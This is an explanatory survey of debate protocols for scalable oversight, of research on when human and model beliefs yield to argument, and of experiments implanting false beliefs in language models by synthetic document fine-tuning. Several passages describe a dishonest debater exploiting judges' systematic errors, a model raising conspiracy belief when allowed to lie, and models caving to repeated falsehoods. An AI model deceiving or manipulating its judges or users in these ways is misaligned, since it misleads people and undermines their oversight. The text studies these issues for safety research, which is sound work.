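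### Doubly-efficient debate

Each later protocol (the rules of a debate) avoids obfuscation in its own way. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) does so by having Alice write everything down. In the basic version, she carries out the whole task in steps small enough for a person to check. Bob reads the transcript and names one step that he thinks is wrong. The judge checks only that step, asking a human if it requires human judgement. If the step is wrong, Bob wins. Otherwise, Alice wins.

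The number of questions put to humans doesn't depend on the length of the transcript. The honest side also needs little more computation than the task itself, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Obfuscation no longer works because Alice can't write out a check of every possible factor of a 617-digit number, and if her argument is short enough to write out, Bob can check all of it.

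People don't all answer a question the same way, so in a further version Alice predicts the probability of each answer. Suppose she is reviewing the research on caffeine and learning, and excludes a study because she expects three quarters of human raters to see a clear flaw in its methods. Bob may stop the debate there. The judge then asks a sample of raters, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

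Small errors in these predictions must not add up to a large one. The theorem therefore assumes there is a number K such that, if no human answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final result changes by less than K × δ. With K = 10, an error of one percentage point in every prediction shifts the result by less than ten points. The number of human answers needed grows with K². In a computation that is very sensitive to small errors, K can be about as large as the number of steps, and then the protocol saves no human answers.

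The guarantee requires someone to write out the full argument in a form people could check. It also requires Bob to recognise the bad step. The theorem assumes that both debaters know accurately how humans would answer any question, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate AI systems. If Bob shares Alice's false belief, he will accept the bad step and let the debate run to its end.

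### Prover-estimator debate

A code reviewer can often tell which parts of a program are likely to contain a bug, even when finding the bug is hard. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) gives Bob this easier job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a sub-claim whose estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. She breaks that sub-claim up in turn, and the process repeats until they reach one that a human can judge directly. Along the way, Alice earns rewards for correctly predicting where Bob's estimates for the parts disagree with his earlier estimate for the whole. In the last round, the human's answer replaces Bob's estimates for the parts.

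To see how this deals with obfuscation, suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob says that exactly one part is false and gives each part a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks a part at random, says that 90% is too low, and lets a human settle it. Nine times out of ten the part is true, and she gains 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. One time in ten it is false, and she loses 0.9. On average she gains

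0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Bob has defended himself without finding the flaw. He only had to express the right amount of doubt.

The drawback is that a dishonest Bob can cast doubt on a sound argument too. If a true conclusion depends on 1,000 true steps, he can give each step a 99.9% chance of being true and still insist that one of them is false. His estimate for any single step is almost right, so an honest Alice can expose only a tiny error at each one. To rule this out, the theorem requires arguments to be ρ-stable, meaning that whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε.

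If a claim depends on what the majority of studies found, and two thirds of them support it, a sixth of all the studies would need to have the opposite result to overturn the majority. That is a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is 4. A chain of 1,000 steps that must all hold has a ρ of 1,000, because the conclusion can be certainly false even when each step has only a 0.1% chance of being false.

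Brown-Cohen and colleagues need stability only so that a truthful Alice can win. If her argument is unstable, she tends to lose even when she is right, but a suitable Bob can still beat false arguments on average. They think it reasonable to distrust an argument that depends delicately on many fuzzy human judgements, and suggest that debaters could prove mathematical sub-claims in a form that a computer can check. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that broke its main theorem. Three researchers who are now co-authors found and fixed the mistake.)

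The guarantee is an average over questions, so any particular answer may be wrong. Alice answers nearly all questions correctly if two conditions hold. First, on almost all questions, she can find a stable argument whose sub-claims she can answer correctly. Second, training reaches an equilibrium in which Alice settles on a strategy and Bob adapts to it.

This helps less with shared blind spots than it might seem. The proof constructs Bob with a procedure that repeatedly compares his estimates with the true answers. Nobody can run that procedure, because nobody has all the true answers. The proof shows that a good estimator of modest size exists, but not that training will find it. If Bob starts as a copy of Alice and both are 99% sure of the same falsehood, Bob will assign it a probability of 99%, and Alice will see no reason to direct the debate to that claim.

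### Drawing a sub-claim at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee with simpler rules. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob checks how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in her answers, using a measure called fractional block sensitivity, which is equivalent to ρ. If the argument is more sensitive than the rules allow, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob draws one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that depend only on the structure of the argument, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way. After a fixed number of rounds, d, a human judges the remaining claim.

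Suppose Alice falsely claims that most of 99 papers support some method, and says that 66 of them do. For her to be wrong about the majority, she must be wrong about at least 17 of those 66. Drawing one of the 66 at random therefore exposes a false sub-claim about a quarter of the time. In general, each round keeps the debate on a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ, so

P(Alice loses when her answer is wrong) ≥ 1/ρᵈ.

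With ρ = 4 and three rounds, a single run has a 1/64 chance of catching a wrong answer. A truthful Alice with a suitable argument never loses, so one loss in many runs is enough to reject her answer, and 300 runs catch a wrong answer about 99% of the time. If every claim has 99 parts, checking everything would mean asking humans about 99³, or 970,299, final claims.

This holds for each question separately, not just on average, and following the rules honestly is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. The protocol also handles shared blind spots better than the other protocols do. Bob doesn't have to know which of Alice's sub-claims are false, or even suspect that any are. If her conclusion is false, some sub-claim must be false, and the random draw can reach it even if both debaters believe it. Similarly, someone drawing numbers at random from Alice's list of primes would eventually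 ask the judge about 91.

The debaters could still share a mistake about how the sub-claims support the conclusion. Li and colleagues assume a simple, correct rule for combining sub-claims, such as a majority vote, that everyone accepts from the start. If the rule is wrong, the conclusion can be false even when every sub-claim is true.

They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats humans as a black box that it can only ask questions. Any such protocol needs on the order of ρᵈ questions to find the flaw. Getting past this limit would take some other access to human judgement, such as reading the "code" that produces it, which they consider implausible. So a false belief that rests on a long and delicate argument still takes many questions to correct, however well the debate is designed.

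### When the human is wrong

All these protocols end with a human answering a small question. The theorems assume that this answer is correct or, if answers vary, that the human's probabilities are correct. But people can be predictably wrong about small questions too.

Researchers at UK AISI make this assumption explicit in a model that treats human answers as a random function, H, which can return different answers to the same question. A computation, M, determines which questions H is asked and how the answers are combined. Running M in full would require far too many human answers, so debate is used in its place. Safety therefore depends on whether M(H), the combined result, is right. If M(H) is wrong, a debate that works perfectly will give the same wrong answer.

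Repeating a question averages out random errors but not systematic ones. If people get some question right only 30% of the time, the majority of 101 independent answers will almost always be wrong. M has to use a different question in such cases, but it usually has no way to detect them.

Rare human errors might do little harm if debates ended at random questions. Suppose a debate can end at any of 1,000 questions, and humans are wrong about 10 of them, but nobody knows which 10. Humans would misjudge a randomly chosen question 1% of the time.

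But debaters don't choose at random. Say Alice makes a true claim supported by 1,000 true steps, and humans would wrongly reject 10 of these steps. If Bob has learned from earlier debates what kind of step people get wrong, he can challenge one of the 10 and win. If he manages this in half of all debates and picks at random in the rest, the share of wrong verdicts is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505,

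or about 50 times the human error rate.

Alice can exploit human errors too. If people readily accept a falsehood, she can make it the only false step in her false argument. An honest Bob who plays perfectly will challenge that step, and so lead the debate to the question that the human gets wrong.

Irving and colleagues saw a mild version of this in a small experiment with handwritten digits. Their judge, a neural network, had to identify a digit from six of its pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge's mistakes were fairly scattered. When an honest debater and a liar took turns picking them, the honest side won 88.9% of the time, but the liar's wins clustered around a few confusions, such as passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. This was probably because the rules allowed debaters to reveal only inked pixels, so the honest one couldn't point to a gap where an 8 would have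 ink.

The UK AISI researchers suggest letting Bob overrule the human on some questions. Before the debate continues, he commits to a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of all questions as unreliable, and he may change the human's answers to those questions however he likes. If humans are wrong about no more than that fraction, an honest Bob can correct all their mistakes, so a false claim can't win because of them. A dishonest Bob can change correct answers too, so Alice needs an argument that would survive any errors on a fraction ε of the questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when such an argument exists.

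In the example, ε is 1%, so Bob may rewrite 10 of the 1,000 answers. If Alice's conclusion needs all 1,000 to support her, he wins by rewriting one. If it needs only a majority and 667 support her, he can reduce that to 657, and she still wins. As with stability, the remedy favours arguments that rest on a lot of independent evidence.

It is only a partial remedy, because someone has to decide which set of questions the 1% refers to. People may be right about 99% of the questions they normally meet, but the debaters might end nearly every debate at strange questions from the other 1%. Researchers can observe which questions trained debaters reach, though they would still have to assume that people answer 99% of those correctly.

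A related objection is that the questions relevant to any one dispute may make up far less than 1% of everything people could be asked, so Bob could mark all of them and win every time. Setting ε is also difficult, because nobody has an answer key for the questions on which people need help. Developers could get a rough estimate by having larger teams of experts spend more time on a sample. They could also raise ε until the system stops doing useful work and then lower it a little, but the protection this gives may not be enough.

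Bob's rule for marking questions to reject is also too large for him to write down. The proposal is to save a copy of Bob at the start, called Cliff, and ask him afresh each time whether to reject a question. The judge can test Cliff on sample questions to check that he doesn't reject too many. But Cliff would already need to know a great deal about human error when the debate began. If he misses the same errors that humans miss, he won't reject the questions those errors affect.

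### Juries

Another way to deal with an unreliable judge is to use several. Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a majority vote might correct for individual judges' prejudices, and that better judges' votes could count for more. The need for juries has grown as evidence of human bias in debates has accumulated. For instance, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetorical tricks moved human verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them.

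In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased judgement as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision. Voudouris is also the first author of a separate 2026 paper on judge hacking. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, it argues that systematic errors can let a dishonest debater win, and that a diverse jury may make this harder. On this argument, a judge has to be reliable on the worst claims the debaters can reach, so an average error rate over typical claims is not enough to establish that the judge is safe.

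An example shows why diversity among jurors matters. Suppose each juror is wrong about 10 of 1,000 questions, the jury decides by majority, and a debater can steer the debate to any question where most jurors are wrong. The table gives the expected number of such questions.

| Jurors | No errors in common, except by chance | Five of the ten errors in common | All ten errors in common |
|---|---|---|---|
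| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 5.1 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 5.0 | 10 |

If jurors make unrelated mistakes, the debater has no question to steer towards about 75% of the time with a jury of three, and about 99% of the time with a jury of five. But the debater needs only one such question. If the jurors share five errors, a larger jury removes their other errors but not those five, and a debater who knows about them can win as reliably as before.

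A jury protects against systematic errors only as far as its members' errors differ, and adding more jurors of the same kind doesn't help. Carro and colleagues found this with juries of copies of one model, where a majority that shared a false belief outvoted the rest. Human jurors come from different backgrounds, but most people still share some mistakes. For example, people who have never studied the question tend to believe that 0.999… is less than 1. A jury drawn from the general public would probably get that question wrong, and a larger jury would be even more likely to do so.

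## Evidence from people whose beliefs resist or yield to argument

A jury that starts out wrong can still reach the right verdict if good arguments change its members' minds. Psychologists have studied for decades when people change their minds this way. People keep some false beliefs despite almost any refutation, but give up others within minutes, including some that many psychologists expected to be immovable.

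### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. An experimenter told some students that they had got 24 out of 25 right, and others that they had got only 10. The experimenter then admitted that the scores had nothing to do with the students' answers. Students who had heard the high score still rated their ability higher than those who had heard the low one. Psychologists call this belief perseverance.

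The experimenters assigned the fake scores at random, so students given high scores and students given low scores had no good reason to differ in their beliefs about their ability, even though a particular student with a high score might really be good at the task. When the experimenter also described belief perseverance to the students and explained how it might affect them, most of the difference disappeared.

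Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) found a likely reason people keep beliefs after the evidence for them is discredited. They gave some people two case histories suggesting that risk-takers make good firefighters, and gave others two that suggested the opposite. People mostly kept their belief after learning that the cases were fictitious, especially if they had written down an explanation for it. Someone who has worked out why good firefighters must be bold has an explanation that doesn't depend on the case histories.

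Similarly, people can keep relying on news after it has been corrected, which is called the continued influence effect. Johnson and Seifert (1994) had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still brought up the paint or gas when asked, for instance, why there was so much smoke. They did this less when the correction came with another explanation for the fire, such as arson.

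The measured effect of corrections depends partly on how researchers calculate it. Chan and Albarracín combined many studies of scientific misinformation in 2023 and found no significant debunking effect on average. Hu, Lu and Yang reran the analysis in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)* and confirmed the result. *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2026) explains that the measure compares the belief a correction removes with the belief that remains. Suppose a false report raises belief in a claim from 40 to 60 on a 100-point scale, and a correction brings it back to 50. The correction has removed 10 points and left 10, so the debunking effect is zero even though the correction reversed half the increase.

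Corrections can also fade. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) found that simple reminders about accuracy made corrections last significantly longer.

### The Monty Hall problem

In these studies, people kept a belief after losing the evidence for it. The Monty Hall problem is closer to a case where people are shown a sound refutation, because the correct answer has a short proof.

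A contestant on a game show picks one of three doors. One hides a car and the others hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, always opens a different door with a goat behind it and offers the contestant the chance to switch. Switching wins two thirds of the time, because the first pick is wrong two times out of three, and whenever it is wrong the car is behind the other closed door. Most people instead think switching makes no difference, since two doors are left.

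The columnist Marilyn vos Savant gave this answer in *Parade* magazine in 1990. She estimated that she received 10,000 letters, most of them disagreeing, and that nearly 1,000 came from people with doctorates. Many readers still objected after she had printed further explanations. The proof requires that the host always reveals a goat. The printed question didn't say this, but vos Savant said that nearly all her critics had understood it. The letter writers weren't a random sample, but expertise clearly didn't protect people from the mistake. The mathematician Paul Erdős rejected the answer when his friend Andrew Vázsonyi showed him a proof, and accepted it only after seeing a computer simulation. He was still unhappy that he couldn't see why it was true.

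Herbranson and Schroeder (2010) had pigeons and students repeatedly play a version of the Monty Hall game. By the end, the pigeons switched 96% of the time, and the students about two thirds of the time. Rewards alone can evidently produce the right behaviour in an animal that couldn't follow the proof. Developers hope for roughly the same effect when they train a model on a judge's verdicts.

### Delusions

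Psychiatrists define delusions partly by their resistance to contrary evidence. In the Capgras delusion, for example, a man insists that an impostor has replaced his wife, and neither his family nor his doctors can talk him out of it.

Some philosophers deny that delusions are beliefs. They argue, much as Davidson did about error, that a belief has to fit reasonably well with a person's evidence, other beliefs and actions. A man with the Capgras delusion, who says an impostor has replaced his wife, may never look for his real wife. Lisa Bortolotti replies in *Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs* (2009) that ordinary beliefs fail the same tests. People hold on to superstitions without evidence, contradict themselves and don't act on their convictions, but nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. Many patients also do act on their delusions. Bortolotti therefore thinks that delusions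 differ from other irrational beliefs in degree. If she is right, a model's refusal to give up a claim after a sound refutation doesn't prove that it was only reciting the claim.

Contradiction from other people does little by itself. In 1959 the psychologist Milton Rokeach brought together three psychiatric patients, each of whom believed he was Christ, and had them meet regularly for about two years. None gave up the belief. One decided that the other two were dead and that machines inside them were talking.

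Cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis is a gentler approach, in which therapist and patient examine the evidence together. Its effects on delusions are small. Mehl, Werner and Lincoln (2015) combined randomised trials and found that delusions improved by 0.27 standard deviations more with the therapy than with usual care, but found no significant advantage over other psychological treatments. Jauhar and colleagues (2014) analysed hallucinations and delusions together and found a benefit of 0.57 standard deviations in trials where the assessors knew who had received the therapy, but only 0.08 where they didn't.

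A newer programme did better by relying less on argument. Freeman and colleagues (2021) treated 130 people who had long believed that others were out to harm them. Half received regular friendly conversation. The other half worked with therapists on problems such as worry and poor sleep, and went into situations they feared to find out whether they were safe. After six months, the therapy group's conviction in their beliefs was 10.7 points lower on a 100-point scale than the conversation group's.

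### When one person persuades a group

Logic puzzles can show what a good argument achieves when people are not frightened and have nothing at stake. In the Wason selection task, people see four cards, such as E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back. Most people choose E, often with 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while no letter behind the 4 could break it.

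Moshman and Geil (1998) found that 9% of students solved the task alone, while 75% of groups of five or six did. If each student independently had a 9% chance of knowing the answer, a group of five would include someone who knew it with probability

1 − 0.91⁵ ≈ 0.38.

For a group of six, the chance that at least one member knew the answer at the start rises to about 0.43. So even if every member who knew the answer had persuaded the rest, fewer than half the groups would have got it right. The sample was only 20 groups, but some of them seem to have worked out an answer that none of their members had at the start.

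The groups might have followed whoever sounded most confident. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) tested this in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* by giving people written arguments against their answers, without any sign of how confident the arguer was. In one problem, in Mercier's wording, Peter is looking at Linda and Linda is looking at Henry. Peter is married and Henry is not. Is someone who is married looking at someone who is not? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Henry, who isn't, and if she is unmarried, Peter is looking at her. Many people say that they can't tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

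Many participants switched to the right answer after reading an argument for it, and hardly any switched to a wrong one. The most confident participants were as likely to change their minds as the least confident. In group discussions, a member with the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even when someone else was more confident.

Seeing the right answer is much less effective at changing people's minds than hearing the argument for it. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, found that the solution to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

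Unlike members of a discussion group, who usually want the group to be right, a debater wants to win. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* concludes that discussion helps most when people disagree but have common incentives. *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* is more encouraging for debate, since it reports that people learned the Wason task as well in competitive auctions as in cooperative groups. But the auction payoffs gave participants feedback that a judge who doesn't know the answer can't give debaters.

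### Corrections rarely backfire

Political beliefs are a harder test. Nyhan and Reifler (2010) gave people a correction of the claim that, just before the 2003 invasion, Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Conservatives who read it became more likely to believe the claim. If corrections often had this "backfire effect", a debater who argued for a true claim could make people less likely to believe it.

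Wood and Porter (2019) tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 participants, and found none that backfired. On average, people across the political spectrum moved towards the facts. Wood and Porter then worked with Nyhan and Reifler, and found that fact-checks of Donald Trump's claims made his supporters' factual beliefs more accurate but didn't change how they felt about him. People can accept that a claim is false and still keep the larger view it supported.

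### AI dialogues about conspiracy theories

Many psychologists have explained belief in conspiracy theories as a way of meeting needs, such as for certainty or control, and so expected evidence to have little effect on believers. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that believers had never been given good enough evidence. They asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. The language model GPT-4 Turbo then argued against each person's reasons in three rounds of conversation, lasting about eight minutes. A control group talked to it about something else, such as cats and dogs.

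In the figures as first published, belief on a 100-point scale fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in one experiment, and by 12.3 points more in another. In the experiment with the larger fall, 27% of the people who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Belief hadn't returned when the researchers contacted these participants again after ten days and after two months.

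The journal *Science* later attached a warning to the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the public dataset contained stray rows from a coding error, and that the analysis hadn't applied the screening rules as the paper described. In September 2026 the researchers released corrected data as *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They still report a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses. In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

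*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tests what makes the conversations work by removing or changing one feature at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Usual version | 10.9 |
| Participants know that the AI will try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| Instructions present the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI tries to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
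| AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| AI uses no facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts and arguments was clearly worse. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, so other features may have smaller effects. In a second experiment, a single message tailored to the person's belief had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

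Researchers disagree about whether the apparent speaker affects how persuasive an argument is. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025, *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, and found no difference. A separate team, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*), studied conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Belief fell by 7.9 points relative to a control group when participants knew they were talking to an AI, and by 13.8 when they thought they were talking to a person. Participants also considered the supposed person more neutral. According to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who think a model is politically biased find it less persuasive.

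These results are encouraging for correction, but they don't show that true claims persuade better than false ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had a model argue either for or against it. When the model was allowed to lie, it raised belief by 13.6 points and lowered it by 12.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut the rise to 4.6 points and left the fall at about 11. The true side did have some advantages. Arguing against a theory changed someone's belief by 40 points or more more often than arguing for it did, and a second conversation correcting the model's falsehoods lowered belief by more than the first had raised it.

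### What separates the cases

Readers of the puzzle about Peter and Linda could check every step, and almost none accepted an argument for a wrong answer. People talking to a chatbot about a conspiracy theory usually can't check its facts during the conversation, and their beliefs moved about as far towards falsehood as towards truth. The comparison is rough because these were different experiments on different people, but it suggests that people respond to arguments in both cases, and that the true side has a reliable advantage only when they can check what they hear. A judge who trusts evidence they can't check may accept a sound refutation and then an equally polished attack on the truth.

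The Monty Hall letters show that being able to check a proof's steps isn't always enough to correct a mistake. The proof is only a few lines long, but the argument that two remaining doors make the odds even is even shorter, and someone who believes it can agree with each line of the proof and still feel sure there must be a trick. To give up the mistake, they need to see where their own argument fails. It overlooks that the host's choice of door carries information, because he knows where the car is and must avoid it.

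A refutation works better when it addresses the reasons a person has for a belief. Telling people that the case histories about firefighters were fictitious didn't address the explanations they had come up with themselves. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) compared personal conversations with a fixed list of facts, within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. The conversations lowered people's belief in their own theories by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list did. Tailoring may not explain all of that difference, because the model was also trying to persuade people, while the list only gave facts. But one tailored message has most of the effect of a conversation, so the back-and-forth probably isn't what matters most. Tailoring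 to a person's values may add little. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 election, and it did no better than tailoring the information.

Identity and personal interest seem to weaken correction but not block it. In the 2024 experiments, people who called their theory extremely important to their worldview still lowered their belief by about 6 points relative to the control group. In *Just the Facts*, the quarter of participants whose friends and family most widely shared the belief moved by 7 points, compared with about 13 points for all participants. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, an experiment by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues with 1,224 believers, also found a substantial fall in belief. However, all these participants take online surveys,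 and committed activists might be much harder to move, as the patients with delusions certainly were.

### Where models differ from people

A model's errors come from its training data, the rewards it received, or limits on what it can compute. It has no friendships or career that depend on its beliefs, so findings about identity and fear are weak evidence about which errors it will keep. The advice to answer a person's own reasons is also harder to apply to a model, because its explanation for an answer may have little to do with how it produced it. People misreport their reasons too, but the conspiracy studies suggest that what they report is often close enough for a rebuttal to work.

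People who change their minds during a conversation keep the change afterwards, and in the 2024 experiments it lasted at least two months. Correcting a model in conversation normally doesn't change its weights, so the next user meets the same error unless someone retrains the model or gives it access to the earlier exchange.

A model's concession is also weaker evidence that it has changed its mind. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which users kept insisting on falsehoods, such as that a square has five sides. Depending on the model, between 0.08% and 12.3% of responses affirmed the false claim, and some models alternated between accepting and rejecting it. A model that gives in to a false claim under pressure might give in to a true one for the same reason, so experimenters need to test whether it also resists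 bad arguments.

The group studies apply least well to debates between copies of one model. Students bring different mistakes and partial insights to a discussion, which is probably how some of Moshman and Geil's groups solved a puzzle that none of their members had solved alone. Copies start with the same mistakes, so they are less able to correct one another.

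## Experiments that implant a false belief and then argue against it

Copies of a model share its mistakes, but an opponent with the correct answer can argue against them. It is hard to study whether that argument corrects the model when the errors are natural. Researchers have no list of the false beliefs a model picked up in ordinary training, and they may not know the answers themselves on the questions where people most need help. They also have no otherwise identical model without the error for comparison.

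Implanting a false belief avoids these problems. Researchers choose the falsehood, so they know the right answer, and they can keep the original model for comparison. They can also vary how plausible the falsehood is and see which beliefs the model still holds after hearing the arguments against them.

### How to implant a belief

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 falsehoods, one at a time, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They sorted the falsehoods into four classes, partly by whether the event came before or after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends.

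| Class | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters passed an anti-abortion amendment in August 2022 |
| After the cutoff | 5 | The United States dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days and never imposed the tariffs |

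The researchers compared three ways of implanting false beliefs. The simplest was a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's first message. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each falsehood, and the researchers kept the best. Another method, AlphaEdit, looks for the layer of the network that holds a fact and changes the weights there, so that the model associates "the optimal temperature for baking a cake" with 450°F instead of 350°F. AlphaEdit handles one short sentence at a time, so the researchers broke each story into many small claims.

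Synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on thousands of invented documents that treat the falsehood as true, worked best. For the cake example, the researchers started with a description of a world where professional bakers heat their ovens to 450°F (about 230°C), use frozen butter and add a quarter of a cup of vanilla. Another model turned descriptions like this into 40,000 documents, such as textbooks and news articles, each about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) long. The researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages, because otherwise the model tended to bring up the implanted subject in unrelated conversations. They then trained Llama to predict all this text, much as in its original training.

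When the researchers trained the model on paraphrases of a single description instead of varied documents, it did about as well on direct questions but was much less likely to use the falsehood in related tasks.

Slocum and colleagues use the term "belief depth" for how closely an implanted belief resembles knowledge from ordinary training. A deep belief affects the model's answers on related subjects, survives scrutiny and looks like other knowledge inside the network. To test the cake belief, they asked the model for smart oven software, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. The fine-tuned model used the false temperature even though none of these questions mentioned it. Across the 24 falsehoods, models given the false claim in a system prompt also tended to apply it to such questions,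 while models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not.

### Four turns of argument

A model that repeats a falsehood and reasons from it might still give it up when challenged. The researchers tested this in four ways:

- They asked an open-ended question with no pressure, as a baseline.
- They told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles.
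- They showed it a passage that asserted the falsehood and asked what was wrong with it.
- They had Claude 4 Sonnet argue with it for four turns, pointing out contradictions and trying to persuade it that the belief was false.

Another model then classified each final answer as true, false or ambiguous.

The warning about false training lowered belief only slightly in the fine-tuned models. When they critiqued a passage, they usually missed the falsehood, except in the least plausible cases. In the debates, they mostly kept their beliefs and often used details from the invented documents to try to convince Claude that it was wrong. Models given the falsehood only in a system prompt often conceded. Belief was weakest and most uneven for the egregious falsehoods, but it could still be strong. After full training on one of these, that programmers use a certain comment to make reviewers skip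 code, the model gave the false answer to about 80% of direct questions.

The debate result is hard to interpret because the opponent's arguments may have been weak. Kansas voters rejected the amendment, which would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution, but in the implanted story it passed by 52% to 48%. In the debate that Slocum and colleagues print, Claude objects that such a narrow win was unlikely to have such immediate legal effects, and that a promise of "reasonable restrictions" doesn't fit with a ban after six weeks. The model replies that turnout was high in rural counties and that the campaign's moderate message won over some voters. Claude never says that the amendment failed. Neither objection is a sound refutation, since an amendment that passes by four points still takes effect, so a model with a true belief ought to resist them too. One transcript can't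 show how typical this was, but at least some of the firmness in these debates was resistance to weak arguments.

The scoring could also hide partial success. The researchers discarded ambiguous answers, so a shift from belief to doubt would not be counted. If, after a debate, a model still asserted the falsehood on 20 of 40 questions and answered "I'm not sure" on the other 20, its measured rate of false belief would be 20/20, or 100%, even though the argument had changed half of its answers.

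These debates also had no judge, so they measure only whether a model accepts a refutation of its own belief. A critique sent back to the model works only if the model accepts it, whereas a judge can decide a debate without the model's agreement.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model would find its own mistake if it had more time to think. They used six of the falsehoods and Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers. They asked it to think in up to 30 steps, or to imagine that it had anywhere from five seconds to a full working day. In another version, they made it use a fixed number of tokens. Each time, they told it to consider whether its knowledge was reliable and consistent with other facts.

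None of this consistently reduced the false belief. The researchers stopped at about 1,200 tokens because beyond that the model repeated itself. In the cake example, Qwen mentioned both temperatures and acknowledged that 350°F was common advice, but still settled on 450°F after nearly 1,000 tokens of thinking.

The model reversed a conclusion it had already stated in at most 10% of its reasoning. These reversals usually went from the false answer to the true one when the falsehood was egregious, but from the true answer to the false one when it was more plausible.

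Thinking might still help. Twelve hundred tokens is less than a thousand words, and many newer models reason for far longer. The researchers also suspect that current training gives models little reason to question what they firmly believe. A model that learned to check its beliefs against one another might do better.

Across several model families, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), larger models believed the falsehoods at least as strongly as smaller ones. The belief was also strong in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, and strongest in the largest of them. One explanation is that larger models learn more from the same documents. These comparisons are evidence against the idea that only weak models hold robust errors, though they used direct questions and choices between two accounts rather than debate.

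### Beliefs that contradict basic knowledge

The egregious falsehoods were more fragile because they conflict with so much else that the model knows. Take the law of gravity. The force that keeps a planet in a circular orbit must equal mv²/r, where m is the planet's mass, v its speed and r its distance from the sun. Under the true law, gravity is proportional to 1/r², which makes the length of the planet's year proportional to r^1.5. Under the implanted law, gravity is proportional to 1/r³, and the year becomes proportional to r². Neptune is about 30 times as far from the sun as the Earth is, so its year should last

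- 30^1.5 ≈ 164 Earth years under the true law
- 30² = 900 Earth years under the implanted law.

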